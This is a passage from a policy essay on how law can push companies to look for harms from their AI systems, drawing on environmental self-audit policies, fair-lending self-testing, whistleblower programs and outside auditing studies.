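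The proposal is modeled on a British law that makes a large organization criminally liable if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organization proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe describes the AI version as a negligence offense with the burden of proof reversed. This matters for strategic ignorance because a company with no logs, test results or monitoring records would have little to show a jury. The proposal could reach all three stages if courts treated logging, classifying and acting on flags as reasonable precautions.

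Slabe prefers this to the law professor Mihailis Diamantis's idea of treating an AI system as an employee whose conduct counts as the company's own. Under Diamantis's approach, the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction and could discourage useful work.

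As written, the offense would exclude many deployers. It covers a company that "developed and deployed" a system, so a hospital that rents a model and never checks the model's advice would probably fall outside it. A company could also write impressive policies that nobody follows, although prosecutors could use its emails to show this, as they did with TD Bank.

Slabe acknowledges that offenses like this rarely produce convictions and says their purpose is to change how companies behave. These offenses can still lead to large settlements. In 2017 the engine maker Rolls-Royce agreed to pay British authorities £497 million over charges that included failing to prevent bribery. It is harder to know how many other companies improved their controls because they feared a similar case.

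The first element may be the weakest part of the proposal, because prosecutors would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the AI system caused the harm. A company that kept no logs might leave them without the evidence to do so, even if it also left itself without a defense. A civil court could make up for the missing evidence with a presumption like Wagner's, but criminal courts would be much more reluctant to convict a company on presumed causation.

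## Rules that protect firms that look, and checks from outside

Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of looking for danger instead of penalizing firms that don't look. In the formula B + P > C + L, such a rule lowers L, the extra liability a firm expects if it knows about a danger. US Section 230 and Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act already protect platforms that look for harmful posts. The best evidence on the effects of such protection comes from US environmental law.

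### Forgiving companies that report their own pollution

The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After the company disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) note that the state would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't investigated.

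The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Audit Policy in December 1995 to make companies less afraid of investigating themselves. One part of a fine takes back the money a company saved by breaking a rule, and the rest is punishment. Under the policy, the EPA still collects the savings. It waives the punishment if the company found the violation through a systematic audit or a similar program, and cuts it by 75% if the company found it in some other way. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists the other conditions. For example, the company must report the violation within 21 days of finding it and normally correct it within 60 days. It gets no relief if the violation caused serious harm or repeated a recent one.

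Many states went further by passing audit privilege or immunity laws. Privilege keeps a company's audit report out of court, while immunity spares the company penalties for violations that it reports and corrects. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, count 22 states with immunity laws, 20 of which also have privilege laws, and four more with only privilege laws. Under the Iowa Legislature's 2016 code, immunity begins when a company notifies the state that it has scheduled an audit, so the company has to commit to an audit before it knows what it will find.

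The law professor David Dana objected in 1996 that immunity weakens a company's reason to prevent violations. A model in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) helps explain why. Suppose a careless factory has a 50% chance of breaking a waste rule, and inspectors would catch 40% of violations. If the fine and cleanup cost $100,000, carelessness costs the factory $20,000 on average. The factory will therefore comply if doing so costs $15,000, but not if it costs $25,000.

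Now suppose the regulator reduces the bill to $10,000 for a factory that audits itself and reports what it finds. If an audit costs $5,000, a careless factory that audits will pay $10,000 on average. The factory with high compliance costs will start auditing and clean up, as the regulator hoped. But the factory with low compliance costs will stop spending $15,000 on prevention, because auditing and reporting violations is now cheaper.

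Dana favored higher fines for violations that outsiders detect. Similarly, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed raising fines for companies that don't investigate. The table shows how this could work in the example.

| Bill for a violation | Factory that can comply for $15,000 | Factory that can comply for $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000, with no discount for reporting | Complies | Takes the risk and doesn't audit |
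| $10,000 if reported, $100,000 if caught | Audits instead of complying | Audits |
| $30,000 if reported, $150,000 if caught | Complies | Audits |

Regulators often can't see how hard a company has looked for violations, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on facts regulators can see: how they found out about the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to fix it.

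### Did pollution fall?

Stafford's 2005 study used inspection records for about 9,500 large hazardous waste facilities from 1992 to 2001. With no audit policies, a typical facility had an estimated 21% chance of committing a violation in a given year. The federal policy was associated with a fall to 18%. If the state also had a privilege, immunity and its own policy of reducing penalties for self-reporting, the estimated chance was 12%.

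The federal result is weak because the policy's own effect was not statistically significant. Stafford also counted only violations that inspectors found, so one that a company reported and corrected would usually not appear. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from companies finding violations before inspectors did, which would still be useful but isn't the same as preventing them.

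Guerrero and Innes looked at pollution directly by comparing industries across states from 1989 to 2003. They estimate that privilege laws reduced toxic emissions by about 8% to 16%, while complete immunity increased them by about 5% to 12%. Immunity didn't save regulators work either. Inspections rose by 7% to 17% in states that adopted it but fell under privilege laws.

These results support Dana's objection to immunity, but they rely on emissions figures that the companies reported themselves. If immunity led more companies to audit, they may have found emissions they had previously failed to report, and reported pollution would have risen even if actual pollution had not. The same problem makes the result for privilege more convincing, because better measurement would have hidden some of the decline.

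Companies that disclose their own violations do seem to improve, at least if they already had fairly good records. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that disclosed violations with similar facilities that didn't, for a total of 19,986. The facilities were matched by industry and by two years of inspections, violations and enforcement actions. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group. The reduction was 23% among facilities with clean records, but only 7% among those with recent violations, which was not statistically significant. Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, since a facility might disclose because a new manager is already cleaning it up.

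Regulators rewarded disclosure with fewer inspections. Toffel and Short found that inspections fell by 17%, again with a clear effect only at facilities with clean records. In the 2007 study, Stafford found a much larger effect at hazardous waste facilities, where disclosing a violation in 2001 cut the chance of an inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average. Facilities with poor records gained the most. The two studies cover different laws. Stafford also followed inspections for only one year, so inspectors may have returned to the facilities with poor records later.

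Companies have reason to abuse a reward this large. Stafford cites research by Pfaff and Sanchirico that found more than 90% of the violations companies disclosed under the Audit Policy concerned reports or record-keeping. Paperwork errors may simply be easier to spot, but some companies may have confessed to small offenses to keep inspectors away from large ones. An AI company could similarly report that its chatbot sometimes gets store hours wrong but never test what the chatbot tells suicidal users.

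It is also unclear how much the threat of inspection encourages firms to disclose violations. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. But *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations with 551 whose violations the authorities discovered, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure.

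In theory, neither factory in the example would pay $5,000 for an audit if inspectors never caught anyone, however large the discount. Few officials inspect chatbots, so a discount for AI companies would probably achieve little by itself. People harmed by a chatbot can also still sue when a regulator is lenient, and their lawsuits may worry the company more than any fine. An audit privilege does restrict these plaintiffs, but only by denying them evidence. Arlen and Kraakman, who prefer the mixed regime of duties and residual liability, concluded that state audit privileges did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report wrongdoing.

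### Narrow protections for lenders, banks and AI companies

Since 1996, US fair-lending law has had a self-test privilege. A lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs, as long as it corrects any violation that probably occurred. But the privilege covers only tests that produce facts the lender could not get from its existing loan files. For example, it covers sending Black and white testers with similar finances to ask for a loan, but not statistically analyzing the lender's past decisions.

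For a lender that uses AI, that analysis is usually the most informative test. Testers can reveal that a branch employee discourages Black customers, but they reveal much less about a model that scores thousands of online applications. The lender could instead run invented applications through the model and argue that this creates new facts, but whether the privilege would apply is less clear. Many lenders therefore have lawyers direct the analysis and rely on attorney-client privilege.

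In December 2018, five federal agencies made a looser promise to banks. They encouraged banks to try new ways of detecting money laundering, including AI. If a pilot program found suspicious activity that a bank's existing system had missed, the agencies would not automatically assume that the existing system was deficient.

The promise was too vague to offer much comfort, since "not automatically" leaves room for a penalty. The statement also did not bind prosecutors. TD Bank could have relied on it in 2023 but still kept quiet about the gap its planned system had revealed. TD had much more to hide than a typical bank, so its silence does not prove that the statement failed elsewhere. Banks and their examiners keep most of their dealings confidential, so outsiders can't easily count the pilots the statement encouraged.

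Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, gives companies a defense if they discover a violation through their own testing, including red-teaming. The defense also applies if they learn of the violation from someone else's feedback, or from an internal review while substantially following a recognized framework for managing AI risk. It seems well suited to companies that fear what their own tests might find.

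However, the law mostly bans intentional misconduct, such as building an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully. If a company's tests show that its hiring software unintentionally rejects more women, the company has not broken this law and doesn't need the defense. A company that set out to reject women would already know that without a test. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, must also give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, so many disputes should end before the defense matters. And the defense does not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws, and it is those lawsuits that would make a bad test result expensive.

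### What a bias test can cost

How much an employer or lender fears a bias test depends heavily on disparate impact law. Under that law, a practice can be illegal if it hurts one group more than others without a good enough justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Such cases often begin with a table of selection rates by race or sex.

The federal government has been retreating from the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop the doctrine from its main fair-lending rule.

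Employers still face disparate impact liability, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and a president can't repeal a statute. Workers can also sue without the government's help. In May 2025 a federal court in California let a nationwide collective action proceed over the claim that Workday's hiring software disadvantages older applicants. State law matters more as federal enforcement shrinks. Under California employment rules in force since October 2025, an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant evidence when someone sues over an automated system.

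Like Section 230, the federal retreat makes it less risky for firms to look for problems, but also gives them less reason to. Some risk remains, because if managers learn that their software rejects far more Black applicants and keep using it unchanged, a plaintiff may cite that decision as evidence of intent.

### Permission to use sensitive data

A company can't easily compare how its software treats different ethnic groups if it doesn't know anyone's ethnicity. European privacy law strictly limits the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, so a company can plausibly say that the law stopped it from checking.

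The EU's AI Act removes much of this excuse. As adopted in 2024, it let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and to some systems that are not high-risk. A bank that rents a credit model may now be able to check the results for its own customers rather than relying on the developer's tests.

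Even with this permission, a company may not have the data, and customers may refuse to provide it. Collecting everyone's religion to check for bias also creates a file that someone could steal or misuse. The permission does not protect a company from liability for what it finds, so a company that was using privacy as an excuse loses that excuse but keeps its original reason not to look. Sex and age were never in the specially protected categories, so a European employer could not convincingly cite privacy as its reason for failing to compare men with women.

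### When lawyers run the investigation

Experience in cybersecurity is a reason for caution about relying on attorney-client privilege to get companies to look for risks. After a data breach, a company usually hires technical experts to find out how the hackers got in. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, about how these investigations work.

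Researchers found that lawyers often take charge of breach investigations to keep the findings privileged, and may tell the investigators not to write a report at all. If the investigators do write one, the lawyers may keep recommendations out of it or limit who can read it, sometimes excluding the company's own security staff, who need to fix the weakness. The lawyers have good reason to worry, because courts have ordered companies to hand over such reports. In 2020, for example, a judge made Capital One give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on its 2019 breach.

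Privilege therefore encourages a company to investigate but can stop it from learning much. An AI company that hired lawyers to oversee red-teaming might hear the findings by phone instead of getting a written report, and an engineer who joined two years later would have no record to read. DLA Piper's advice to have outside lawyers review hiring audits carries the same risk.

Environmental audit privileges offer a better model. They protect the audit report, so a company has less reason to avoid writing one. Guerrero and Innes explain that these privileges typically exclude records that another law requires and are lost if the company doesn't diligently correct what it found. A similar rule for AI could protect a red-team report while leaving the logs available to victims. It would still deprive some victims of the best evidence that a company knew about a fault. That may be acceptable if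 the company fixes the fault, but most of the harm would fall on victims injured before the fix.

### Employees who speak up

These protections still let the company decide whether to look, but its employees can reveal what it decided. An engineer may not know what a canceled test would have found, but can say who canceled it and why. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at large AI developers if they report a serious danger. It also requires those developers to provide an anonymous way to report internally. SB 53 would not protect a nurse who reported that her hospital never checks its diagnostic software, though another law might.

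Some laws also let agencies pay people for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and the Treasury Department runs a similar program for money laundering. An employee whose evidence led to a $100 million penalty could receive $10 million to $30 million. That could make up for a ruined career, but it's available only if the company broke a law the program covers. Failing to test a chatbot usually isn't a securities offense unless the company misled investors about it.

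Confidentiality agreements can undo these protections. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back former employees' vested shares if they didn't sign a promise not to criticize the company. It dropped the terms after reporters revealed them. Whistleblowers also can't report a risk that nobody thought to ask about, and a small deployer may employ nobody who understands the system well enough to ask.

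### Outside researchers and testers

Outside researchers can find problems that a company's employees never looked for, but they often need data that the company controls. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society, and others can use public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. Outside access makes it harder for a platform to stay ignorant of patterns in its users' posts. It works less well for private chatbot conversations, which researchers should not be able to read freely,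 and it doesn't help if nobody kept the records.

Outsiders can test a live system even when records are missing. Figueira and colleagues studied how chatbots respond to simulated children without needing any company's logs. But many AI companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, and a tester who tries may lose access. In 2024 hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people for good-faith safety testing.

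A company can also invite testers in and give them much more access, but then it usually chooses and pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, shows why this matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random and rechecked some of the auditors' readings. A central fund paid these auditors, who later earned more for accuracy. False reports that a factory met the standard fell by 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

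Auditing a chatbot is harder than measuring smoke because there is often no agreed standard to check it against. But AI auditors who hope for repeat business have the same reason to be lenient as pollution auditors do. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and charge companies a standard fee, although it would need enough qualified people to fill the list.

Outside checks can be useful even when they depend on a company's cooperation. In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which the company then narrowed. A written finding from outsiders can also give a company the specific suspicion that a court looks for in a willful blindness case. A company that foresees this may not invite outsiders at all, so voluntary reviews will probably reveal least about the companies with the most to hide.
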